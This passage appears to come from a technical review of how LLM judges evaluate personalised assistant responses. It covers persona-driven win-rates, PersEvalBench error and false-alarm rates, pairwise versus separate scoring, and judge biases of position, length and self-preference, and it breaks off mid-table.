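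Reading down a column shows the effect of the prompts, because the persona stays the same while the answers change. When the beginner's problems mention what the beginner wants, GPT-5.1's win-rate against GPT-OSS-20B rises from 3% to 77%. Neutral rewording hardly changes the win-rate, but even a word or two about preferences makes some difference. Asking for a "simple" function raises it to 16% for the beginner, and asking for an "efficient" one lowers it from 91% to 84% for the advanced developer. The rows with personalised prompts mix the effects of the prompts and the judge, since both the answers and the judge differ between personas.

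The 90-point range is probably close to the largest effect that information about a user can have on win-rates. GPT-5.1 tended to write concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like explanations, and the personas state which style they prefer. The beginner wants code that is "very clear and well-explained", and the advanced developer wants "minimal guidance and concise outputs". A judge that reads a preference history has to infer what the user prefers, and the two responses may not differ in that respect. For the other two pairs of models in the study, the win-rate on original prompts varied by 18 and 24 points between personas.

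Small differences between profiles can also change win-rates a great deal. One profile was based on the public videos of Fireship, a YouTube channel about advanced programming, and described an expert who likes simple, tutorial-style explanations. On 25 of the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 28% of comparisons for this profile, compared with 91% for the invented advanced developer. Labelling both users "advanced" would lose the information that decides the comparison.

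Itzhak and colleagues did not run a judge without a persona, so their results don't show how far each persona moves the judge from its generic verdict. The four personas do act as wrong-user controls for each other, which shows that the content of the description matters and not just its presence. The human evidence is also limited. Six graduate students, judging from the same personas rather than for themselves, agreed with the judges in 89% of comparisons on the original prompts. But the researchers had chosen short answers on which at least two judges agreed. On the few personalised prompts, the students agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with each other only 40% of the time.

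### Rankings for individual users

Users' own votes can show how much the winning response should depend on the user. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated personal model rankings for Chatbot Arena users, and the correlation between these and the overall ranking varied widely. With Elo ratings, correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90, and about 70% of users were below 0.5. With Bradley-Terry, 57% were below 0.1.

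Elo gives a much higher average correlation than Bradley-Terry from the same votes, so the gap between them can't be due to taste. This weakens the apparent evidence that different users need different models. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is also more sensitive to luck when there are few votes. If a model wins all its comparisons for one user, the standard Bradley-Terry calculation gives no finite estimate of its strength.

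The confidence intervals are narrow, such as 0.39 to 0.48 for the Elo average. They come from resampling the 115 correlations, so they show how precisely the study measured the average, not how reliable each user's ranking is. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would be a better check of reliability. If a user's two rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from the overall ranking, the user's disagreement with the overall ranking is mostly noise.

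These users also wrote their own requests and saw different answers. A programmer and a novelist could rank the models differently because one model is better at code, even if both people would prefer the same answer in any given pair. Tests with fixed responses remove this source of disagreement, which makes it easier to study the judge on its own. But a developer choosing a model for a particular user also needs to know which requests that user will send.

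### Past behaviour and live experiments

A company can check a judge against a live A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product and the company measures how they behave. In *As It Was*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2026) did this for music search at Spotify. They gave each search result a short card summarising how people had responded to it, or to similar results, after similar searches. One judge saw the results with these cards and another saw the same results without them, so only the behavioural evidence differed.

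When the researchers compared the judges with a live A/B test, the judge with the cards agreed more consistently with the winning version, although its agreement was still only moderate. In a separate test on 6,000 pages of search results, the cards improved the correlation with users' preferences by about 5% overall and by 91% where the two judges disagreed. These are relative gains, so 91% could mean a rise from 0.11 to 0.21. The preference estimates in that test came from past interactions, as the cards did, so unless the two covered different periods, the judge may have seen some of the data it was scored against. The A/B test and a 15% gain in correlation with human relevance ratings are better evidence that the cards help.

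The cards pool many users' behaviour, so they are more like a record of what most people want from a search than one person's history. If a thousand people who type "hello" play the Adele song, the card helps the judge with the typical user but misleads it about someone looking for Lionel Richie. The study supports giving a judge evidence from real behaviour, but a personalised judge would still need its own test.

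Agreement with a single A/B test is weak evidence, because a judge choosing at random would pick the winner half the time. *SAER*, a system from Amazon that judges shopping recommendations, preferred an algorithm that also increased clicks in a large live experiment. Its developers rightly call this result preliminary. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running judges on data from A/B tests to see whether the version the judge preferred did better with users. A developer with a dozen or more finished tests could run the judge with no history, with the user's own history and with another user's, and see which version of the judge picks the winner most often. Collecting enough tests may take time, since only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with a successful change that the company releases.

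### When the assistant and the judge read the same profile

Even with the responses held fixed, an assistant and a judge that read the same description of the user can make the same mistake. Suppose both read that Ruth likes short answers. The assistant writes three sentences about her interview, and the judge picks them over a long plan because they are short. If Ruth wanted the plan, the assistant has failed her, but its response still counts as a win.

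In the extreme case, the judge always picks the response that fits the persona, and the win-rate contains no information about users. An assistant that always follows the persona would then win 100% of comparisons against a generic assistant that always does the opposite, whether the persona is right for 60% of requests or for 30%. If the judge instead works from separate evidence and is right 75% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the persona's, the win-rate is 55% in the first case and 40% in the second. These win-rates differ from the persona's actual accuracy by 5 and 10 points, but they still show that the first persona is better than the second.

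The wrong-user control doesn't catch this problem and can hide it. If a response mentions Ruth's bicycle, a judge with her history treats the mention as a relevant personal detail, while a judge with another user's history treats it as an odd remark. This widens the gap between the two conditions, even though Ruth may not want her bicycle mentioned in a reply about a job interview.

Methods papers often share evidence in a less obvious way. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which learns a few scoring functions common to all users, then estimates from each user's choices how much each function matters to them. Most of the paper's tests use simulated users. In one dataset, each of the 84 users had two assigned traits, one of which might be a liking for concise answers. A language model played each user and chose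 between responses. PReF learned from those choices, and an LLM judge compared its personalised responses with ordinary ones.

The main text doesn't give the judge's prompt, but the judge presumably has to read a simulated user's traits to judge for that user. PReF never reads the traits itself, but learns from choices that a language model made while reading them. A win therefore shows that PReF inferred what the simulated user was supposed to like. That is a reasonable test of the learning method, but it doesn't show that a person who likes concise answers would prefer the result.

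This matters most when the paper compares PReF with other kinds of personalisation. The real participants in PRISM had not all rated the same responses, so the researchers used language models to play them and make additional choices. PReF won 76.7% of comparisons with ordinary responses after five choices and 80.2% after ten, while responses that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9%. But if a simulated participant both supplied the choices and judged the results, PReF had learned from its own judge, while the instructions came from a real person. That person might have preferred the responses that followed the instructions.

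*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) also uses an LLM judge to define what its users prefer. The researchers checked each preference with four prompts that varied the order and the labels of the two answers. The judge chose the same answer under all four prompts in only 54% to 55% of cases. In the rest, the preference that a method must learn depends partly on the prompt's layout.

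Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 requests. PReF learned from a volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between PReF's response and an ordinary one from GPT-4o, without knowing about this division. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is far better evidence than the simulated results, because the people who supplied the preferences also judged the responses. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which suggests that the benefit varied a lot between volunteers.

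The human test still leaves open whether PReF had learned individual tastes or had only moved GPT-4o's answers in a direction that most people like. Showing each volunteer some responses personalised for another volunteer would have separated the two explanations. *Less Is Personal* (2026) does a similar check on a model that writes personalised text, by replacing the user's profile with records from other users, some matched on content and some picked at random.

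### Reserving part of the history for the judge

When users can't judge the responses themselves, a developer can at least give the assistant and the judge different parts of each user's history. For example, the assistant might get Ruth's choices about the egg, the email and force majeure, while the judge gets those about the bicycle, the film and the mortgage. Ruth chose short answers in all of the assistant's examples but a long one in one of the judge's, so the judge has some chance of detecting that three sentences may not be enough for an interview.

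The user's history has to be split between the assistant and the judge by whole conversations. If some pairs from one PRISM message go to the assistant and the rest to the judge, both see the same answers. Any persona or summary also has to come from only one part of the history. An assistant's built-in memory can undo the split, because it may already contain facts from the conversations that the developer set aside for the judge.

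The developer can measure how much shared evidence inflates the win-rate by having the judge compare the same responses twice, once with the part of the history that the assistant used and once with the reserved part. Both parts should contain the same number of choices. If the personalised assistant wins 68% of comparisons with the shared part and 60% with the reserved part, much of its advantage probably comes from repeating what the judge has read. The developer can then swap the two parts, generate new responses and average the results, so the outcome depends less on how the history was divided.

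Reserving choices reduces accuracy when histories are short. For the median user in Ryan and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, each side would get only three or four pairs. A judge with so few choices may be too unreliable to be worth running, as P-GenRM's low agreement when given one or two choices suggests. Dividing the history also can't remove mistakes that both parts lead to. Five of Ruth's six choices favour short answers, so most ways of dividing them will lead the assistant and the judge to the same guess about Thursday's interview.

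## Judging whether a response uses the history properly

A judge that reads a user's whole history still has to work out which parts of it apply to the current request. A preference can be genuine and correctly recorded, yet wrong to act on. The examples below come from PersEvalBench, by Liu and colleagues, and from a benchmark that Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*

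| Problem | What the history contains | New request | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | The user insisted on an online-only degree, then got regular working hours and accepted hybrid courses | Which programmes to consider | Recommends only online programmes |
| Someone else's | The user likes high-protein food | Dishes for a child who has started to like vegetables | Adds meat, eggs, tofu or shrimp to every dish |
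| Another task | The user rents out a holiday home and never refunds holiday bookings | Whether to ask a restaurant about its cancellation policy | Builds its advice around the user's own policy as a host |
| Wrong weight | The user needs one-to-one appointments because of severe social anxiety, and prefers female practitioners "if possible" | An urgent search for a dermatologist | Makes the practitioner's sex the main criterion |

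The degree example is hard because the user called the old requirement "non-negotiable" and mentioned the new one in passing. A judge that goes by emphasis will accept the faulty response.

A response can also give a preference too little weight. In another PersEvalBench scenario, a parent's car breaks down at 4:15, and the daycare charges a penalty if they collect their daughter after 5:30. The faulty response mentions the deadline, then suggests working on two or three things in parallel. A judge that only checks whether the response mentions the deadline would miss the mistake.

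### How PersEvalBench works

PersEvalBench has 403 scenarios. Each is a conversation of about 27 turns on average, usually covering two or three tasks and ending with a new request. A language model planned each scenario, deciding which facts about the user the answer must satisfy, which could guide it and which it should ignore. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the conversation and two responses to the last request. One response uses the history correctly and the other contains one deliberate mistake. The researchers tried to match the two in accuracy, completeness and style so that a judge could not identify the faulty one by its general quality.

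The judge reads the conversation and one response, then answers RIGHT, UNDER (too little use of the history) or OVER (too much use or misplaced use). Liu and colleagues report two rates:

- The error recognition rate is the share of faulty responses for which the judge gives the correct error verdict. Of the 403 faulty responses, 130 are UNDER errors and 151 are OVER errors. The other 122 are mixed, such as following an outdated preference in place of the current one, so either error verdict counts.
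- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct responses that the judge labels UNDER or OVER.

Two people checked 100 of the faulty responses and found the intended mistake in 88. The researchers rewrote the other 12. At that rate, about 36 of the remaining 303 would also lack the intended mistake, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%.

Two graduate students then judged the same 100 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. The table compares them with four LLM judges.

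| Judge | UNDER errors recognised (of 36) | OVER errors recognised (of 40) | Mixed errors recognised (of 24) | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of two | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The biggest gap is in UNDER errors. Each student recognised 34 of the 36, while Kimi, the best judge in the table, recognised 23. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but withheld its individual scores, so the best judge may be missing from the table.

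The two students recognised 62.5% and 50% of OVER errors. Kimi recognised more, but it also wrongly flagged 26 correct responses, compared with four and seven for the students. GLM-5 raised nine false alarms and recognised 60% of OVER errors, close to the students' average. People and LLM judges therefore seem about equally good at spotting overuse when they are equally cautious. The students' scores also suggest that it is often unclear whether an unnecessary reference to the past counts as a mistake.

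Judges often noticed an error but labelled it as the opposite type. Across the 130 UNDER errors, 26.6% of the five judges' verdicts were OVER. For example, a nurse with irregular shifts can't commit to fixed times, and the faulty response tells her to join a structured programme now. A judge could call that OVER, reasoning that the response assumes a regular schedule she never mentioned. The researchers read the explanations for all 173 such verdicts. Every one cited something real from the conversation but misjudged whether, where or how strongly it applied. Excluding responses that also contained an unintended OVER error, the rate was still 21.1%.

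If the judge labels missed preferences as overuse, a developer may make the assistant use the history less when it should use it more.

Judges were also worse at deciding how much a preference should count than whether it applied at all. Kimi, GLM-5 and DeepSeek caught 68% to 73% of errors about whose preference it was, which task it concerned or whether it was current, but 57% to 59% of errors about how strong it was or whether it carried over to another kind of task. The hardest mistake to catch was letting a minor preference override a more important need, as in the dermatologist example. Kimi caught 42.6% of these, and the other three judges caught between 11% and 28%.

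### False alarms

A judge that labelled every response OVER would recognise 67.7% of the errors in PersEvalBench, more than any judge with published scores. It would also mark every correct response as wrong. The error recognition rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

Across all 403 scenarios, Kimi recognised 66.5% of errors and GLM-5 recognised 64.3%. Kimi's false-alarm rate was about twice as high, at 24.6% compared with 12.2% for GLM-5.

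False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where most responses are probably fine. Suppose an assistant misuses the history in 100 of 1,000 responses. At the benchmark's rates, Kimi would correctly label about 67 of the faulty responses and wrongly flag about 221 of the 900 correct ones. GLM-5 would correctly label 64 and wrongly flag 110. With either judge, more than half of the flagged responses would be fine.

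Liu and colleagues tried two prompts that structured the judges' reasoning. When the four judges first listed the relevant evidence, they all recognised more errors but also raised more false alarms. When they filled in a table showing whom each preference belonged to, what it covered and whether it was current, all four recognised fewer errors, and three raised fewer false alarms. The prompts mostly changed how strict the judges were rather than making them more accurate.

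Assistants face a similar trade-off. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models which more often apply a user's preferences where appropriate also apply them more often where inappropriate. A developer should therefore count UNDER and OVER errors separately for each assistant, because a new version could halve one kind and double the other with little change in the total.

### How much of the history the judge needs

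Liu and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed what the judges could see. The error column in this table averages the four judges with published scores. The false-alarm column averages all five judges, except in the full-history row, where only four scores are public.

| What the judge sees | Errors recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 47% | 22.1% |
| The request and the last six turns | 57% | 30.6% |
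| The full history | 56% | 12.6% |
| The full history with the relevant turns highlighted | 59% | 12.5% |
| The request and the relevant turns only | 57% | 24.0% |

Without seeing the user's history, judges caught about 75% of errors in which a response claims to know something about the user and builds its advice on that claim, because such a response looks suspicious on its own. They caught only 31.7% of UNDER errors this way, because a response that overlooks an allergy can look normal to a judge that doesn't know about the allergy.

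Cutting the history to the last six turns didn't reduce error recognition, but it more than doubled false alarms. A developer who measured only error recognition would conclude that the shorter history was just as good.

Highlighting the relevant turns helped by only a few points, so finding them was not the main difficulty. These conversations are short, however, and highlighting might help more with a history of several hundred conversations, where the judge could easily overlook a relevant turn. Removing everything except the relevant turns nearly doubled the false alarms. The researchers examined 50 of these and traced 78% to the missing context. For example, the judge treated details as invented when the deleted turns supported them.

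A further test on 50 scenarios deleted either the turns that stated the relevant preference or the same number of unrelated turns. The last column shows how often a judge judged both responses in a scenario correctly.

| Turns deleted | Errors recognised | False alarms | Both responses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 12.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated turns | 62.8% | 14.4% | 60.8% |
| Relevant turns | 60.8% | 67.6% | 19.6% |
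| The whole history | 46.0% | 20.8% | 38.8% |

Deleting the relevant turns raised false alarms by 55.2 points, while deleting unrelated turns raised them by 2.0. A history without the relevant turns also led to far more false alarms than no history. The degree example suggests why. Without the update about working hours, the judge sees only the user's insistence on online courses, so a correct recommendation of a hybrid course looks like a mistake. With no history, the judge sees no preference that the recommendation contradicts.

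The same thing can happen when a developer shortens a history to fit the prompt or uses a search program to select parts of it. Suppose an assistant gives Ruth a long answer about pensions because she chose the long answer about mortgages. If the judge sees only her other five choices, it will probably conclude that the assistant ignored her preference for short answers.

If the history is split between the assistant and the judge, as the previous section suggested, the judge may count correct use of the part it doesn't have as a mistake, which would lower the personalised assistant's win-rate. A judge that checks for misuse should therefore get the whole history, even if another judge that predicts the user's choice gets only the part withheld from the assistant.

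### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

Liu and colleagues also tested whether judges could tell the correct response from the faulty one in each scenario. In one format, the judge saw both responses and chose the one that used the history more appropriately. In the other, it scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The pairwise judge was right 89.0% of the time and chose the same response regardless of presentation order in 90.5% of pairs. When scoring separately, the judge gave the correct response a higher score in only 63.0% of pairs.

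This gap exaggerates the difference between the formats. The separate scores were tied in 35.9% of pairs, so the faulty response scored higher in only about 1%. If a coin flip settled each tie, separate scoring would be right about 81% of the time, eight percentage points below pairwise comparison.

Comparing responses side by side can reveal differences that separate scores miss, though. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena requests, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the dataset's reference scores favoured one response. GPT-5's pairwise verdicts agreed with the reference scores in 78.5% of these pairs. Agreement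 was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

The 89.0% is relevant to most win-rates, which also come from pairwise comparisons, but it may not hold in a real test. In PersEvalBench, the two responses were meant to differ in only one important way, their use of the history. In a real test, a personalised response and a generic one may also differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy, and any of these can decide the verdict.

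Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily style can change a judge's verdict. They rewrote the response a judge had rejected so that it sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while trying to keep the content the same. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse. When two responses were equally good, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%.

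Pairwise judges can also pick a winner when they have little reason to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small GPT models often changed their pairwise verdicts on repeated runs, even when they had scored the two responses nearly equally. A developer could collect both scores and pairwise verdicts, then check how many of the personalised assistant's wins come from pairs with tied scores. Landesberg's results show that these wins are still evidence, but they are the most likely to depend on style or chance.

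### Responses that real users compared

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a judge against users' own verdicts on pairs of responses that differed in all the usual ways. Its 87 participants supplied recent ChatGPT requests and an editable profile of memories about themselves. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each request twice, once with nine of the person's memories and once with none, and the person chose the answer they would rather receive. The researchers selected requests for which the memories made a substantial difference to the answer.

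Giving the model memories didn't make its answers more popular. When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged as much personal context as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

GPT-5.2 then judged the 291 pairs for which people had expressed a strong preference. It could read the memories and saw each pair in both orders, but it agreed with the users only 57.9% of the time. Always picking the answer without memories would have matched users 55.0% of the time. The judge picked the answer with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while users picked it in 45.0%. That works out to about 78% of the pairs where the user preferred that answer and 58% of the pairs where the user preferred the other. A developer relying on this judge would have reported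 a clear win for memory when users had slightly preferred the answers without it. One likely cause is that LLM judges often reward visible mentions of a user's details, as Zhang, Liu and August found.

Giving the judge explicit criteria, such as whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer made unsupported assumptions, raised agreement only from 58.1% to 59.6% when it saw each pair in one order. The judge still had to decide how much weight to give each criterion. A simple statistical model that learned the weights from other users' choices reached 72.8%. In that model, the strongest predictors of a preference for the answer with memories were that it had more headings and was longer, ahead of anything to do with the memories.

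Agreement could not have been much higher than this, because people's own judgements were not consistent. Ten people repeated some of their judgements three days later, and even where they had first expressed a strong preference, they chose the same answer only 73.9% of the time.

The study measured what people preferred, not whether each answer used the memories correctly, so it doesn't contradict the 89.0% in PersEvalBench. But a win-rate is supposed to measure preference, and a judge with the user's memories barely beat a fixed rule at judging preference.

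### Telling the judge which preferences apply

Feng and colleagues found much closer agreement between a judge and people. Their benchmark pairs everyday requests with preferences and labels each preference according to whether the answer should ignore it, take it into account or follow it strictly. GPT-4.1 rated the severity of five kinds of error in each response from 0 to 5. These included restricting an answer to what fits a preference that should not restrict it, and leaving out a preference that applies. Two people rated responses under the same guidelines, and the agreement between them and GPT-4.1 was 0.87 on a measure called quadratic-weighted kappa:

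κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) ÷ (average squared difference if the same ratings were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. A kappa of 0.87 therefore means the judge seldom mistook a serious error for a trivial one, though it could still have differed from people by one point fairly often.

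The task was easier than the one in PersEvalBench because the judge's prompt included the correct label for each preference. In the example of the child's dinner, the prompt would say that the response should ignore the parent's preference for protein, so GPT-4.1 would only have to check whether it did. The human raters followed the same guidelines, so they presumably had the labels too, which would have brought their ratings closer to the judge's.

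A separate test of GPT-4.1 suggests that the labels helped a great deal. When the model had to choose the label for a single preference, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 95% for people and 33% for random guessing. It correctly labelled 96% of the preferences that an answer had to follow, but only 28% of those that an answer should ignore, so it treated far too many preferences as relevant. The figure for people is a little high because the researchers had dropped examples on which annotators kept disagreeing with the label. Still, a model that gets nearly half of the labels wrong would probably not match people so closely if it had to choose them before rating each response.

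Feng and colleagues didn't run their judge without the labels, so we don't know how much the labels helped. Their result supports using an LLM judge to check responses against an answer people have already worked out. A developer with a fixed set of test requests could ask users to mark which of their preferences apply to each one, then include those labels in the judge's prompt. For Ruth's interview, the label would show whether she still wants a short answer, which the judge would otherwise have to guess from her six past choices.

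## Biases of the judge and how a user's history affects them

An LLM judge can favour a response for reasons unrelated to the user, such as its position in the prompt, its length or the model that wrote it. Researchers have measured these biases in many generic judges, but rarely in judges that see a user's history. In personalised evaluation, some judges also reward a response for mentioning facts about the user, even when the mention doesn't improve it.

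### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, which leaves the judge little else to base its choice on. Personalised evaluation probably includes many such pairs, since both responses may be accurate and differ only in how well they suit the user.

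*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. On average, judges picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Always picked the first | Always picked the second | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
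| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

Qwen3 32B favoured neither position overall, but the order still changed almost a third of its verdicts.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models from early 2026. It measured position bias as the distance between the first response's share of wins and 50%. This was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so newer models vary too. The tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them look worse than they are in normal use. Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias of the 21 judges, yet it gave almost identical verdicts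 on repeated runs.

The direction of position bias can also change between tasks. GPT-4o mini favoured the first response in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it favoured the second when comparing summaries. A correction measured on one task may therefore increase the bias on another. The usual remedy is still to judge each pair in both orders.

No published study appears to compare position bias with and without a user's history. A relevant history could reduce the bias by making it clear which response is better for that user. Liu and colleagues' pairwise judges, which read the user's whole conversation, seldom changed their choice when the order of the responses changed. However, the researchers didn't report how often judges that hadn't read the conversation changed theirs.

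The order of responses in a user's history can also cause position bias. If the prompt lists Ruth's chosen response first in all six examples, the judge may learn to answer "First" whatever the new responses contain. The developer should shuffle the order of the responses within each example. A developer who already runs the judge with no history, the user's own history and another user's history can run each condition with the new responses in both orders. Comparing how many verdicts change in each condition measures the history's effect on position bias.

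### Length

Judges tend to favour longer responses, which can look more thorough even when the extra text adds little. People often prefer longer responses too, so a judge is biased only to the extent that it favours them more than people do. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people were about equally likely to choose the longer response when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When it was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap.

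Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, and suggest that length is now a minor concern with a standard prompt. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprising because even people favoured longer responses in the other study. The two studies used different responses and measures, so it isn't clear how much of the bias remains.

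The usual remedy for length bias is to estimate statistically what the win-rate would be if both responses were equally long. In personalised evaluation, this can hide real improvements, because length is often part of the user's preference. If an assistant learns that a user likes short answers and wins because its answers are short, adjusting for length removes that improvement from its win-rate.

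Information about the user can reverse a judge's preference for length, as Itzhak and colleagues' coding personas did. But those personas stated which style the user wanted, so the test doesn't show whether a judge that infers a preference for short answers from past choices would favour them too much or too little.

To check this, a developer can split users into those who usually choose short answers and those who usually choose long ones, then compare the judge's choices with the users' own in each group. Suppose the first group picks the longer response 30% of the time and the judge picks it for them 45% of the time, while the figures for the second group are 70% and 75%. The judge's choices reflect the difference between the groups, but it still picks the longer response too often, and the error is larger for people like Ruth.

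A judge's general liking for long or formal text can also raise a system's score without any personalisation, as *APM* (2026) points out.

### The judge's own model family

Many judges favour responses written by themselves or by related models. One explanation is that they favour familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text in its own style is easy for it to predict. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour predictable text, whoever wrote it.

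Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of people and of unrelated judges. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model by an extra 5.2 to 11.0 points. But GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points and was 7.0 points harsher on those of an older GPT-4, so family alone doesn't determine the bias. On average, the bias was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety. If the bias is larger on subjective questions, it could be especially large when a judge is asked which response a particular user would like.

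*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider range among ten models from 2024 and early 2025. GLM-4-Flash won 34% of comparisons when it judged its own answers, compared with an average of 18%, while GPT-4o underrated its own answers.

The simplest remedy is a judge from a model family that wrote neither response. If that isn't possible, the developer can repeat the test with judges from several families and see whether the result holds. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) did this for 200 pairs of responses written with and without a persona. Qwen and Gemini judges rated the responses with a persona slightly more correct, while GPT and Claude judges rated them less correct, so the conclusion from a single judge would have depended on which one was used.

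Averaging over several judges works only if their biases differ. UDA trains a small network to move each judge's ratings towards the group's average. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on a set of 100 prompts. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that it can reinforce a bias that most judges share. Shared mistakes seem to be common. In Mikhailov and colleagues' test, the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict in 8.9% of comparisons, and no panel of judges beat the best single judge.

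When a developer compares an assistant with and without memory, the same model usually writes both responses. This prevents a judge from favouring one model over another, but the result can still depend on the judge. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) tested Reconsider, a prompt that tells a companion chatbot when to use, mention or ignore a memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 compared replies written with and without this prompt in 80 invented scenarios that included the user's background. On replies from a GPT model, Reconsider lost by 6 points when GPT-6 Pro was the judge and won by 17.5 when Fable was.

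The two judges also scored the ordinary replies from 1 to 5, and each scored its own company's model relatively high. GPT-6 Pro's scores minus Fable's were 0.27 points higher for GPT replies than for the rest, and 0.18 points lower for Claude replies. Self-preference may persist when a judge has information about the user, although the two judges could have had different standards. Guo and colleagues didn't run the judges without this information, so we can't tell from the study whether it made any bias stronger or weaker.

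A user's choice history might create another form of this bias. If most of the responses Ruth chose came from one model, the judge could mistake that model's style for her taste.

### What models infer about real users

Before an assistant or a judge can use facts about a user, a model often has to extract them from conversations and decide which matter. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August checked both steps and the personalised responses against human judgement, using data covering 50 real users and 550 conversations.

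For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting attributes of each user, such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer". Three annotators checked 1,983 attributes from 47 real users and 30 simulated ones. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real, which suggests tests with simulated users make this step look easier than it is.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 doubtful attributes by their main fault. Just over half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". Another 20% lacked evidence. In 16%, the model confused the task with the person, for example by taking "five years of marketing experience" from a fictional cover letter. A judge that reads only the resulting profile cannot spot these mistakes, and may reward a response for matching traits the user doesn't have.

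A small classifier trained on the annotations caught 93% of the faulty attributes, though about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were acceptable. After the extraction model revised the flagged attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 attributes. Running this check before giving a profile to a judge takes fairly few resources.

For the second step, three annotators and five language models marked whether an attribute should affect the answer to a request, across 3,969 attribute-request pairs. Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the attributes that models marked as relevant were marked irrelevant by a majority of annotators. For example, an untrained Qwen3 4B marked the user attribute "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode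 and a scale in music.

The models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other or with the models. Average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. A developer who checks one LLM judge against another could therefore be reassured when both make the same mistake. The annotators could see the models' votes, which may have pulled them towards the models, so the real disagreement between people and models could be larger.

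Training helped here as well. After Qwen3 4B was trained on the annotators' decisions, 61% of the attributes it marked as relevant were relevant according to people, up from 27%. However, it found 67% of the relevant attributes, down from 94%. The test set covered only five requests, so the improvement may be smaller on others.

### Reward for visible personalisation

In the study's last stage, Zhang, Liu and August gave the five models the attributes that people had marked as relevant, then paired each model's personalised responses with generic ones. The three annotators and the same five models, now acting as judges, rated each pair once for each relevant attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

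| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
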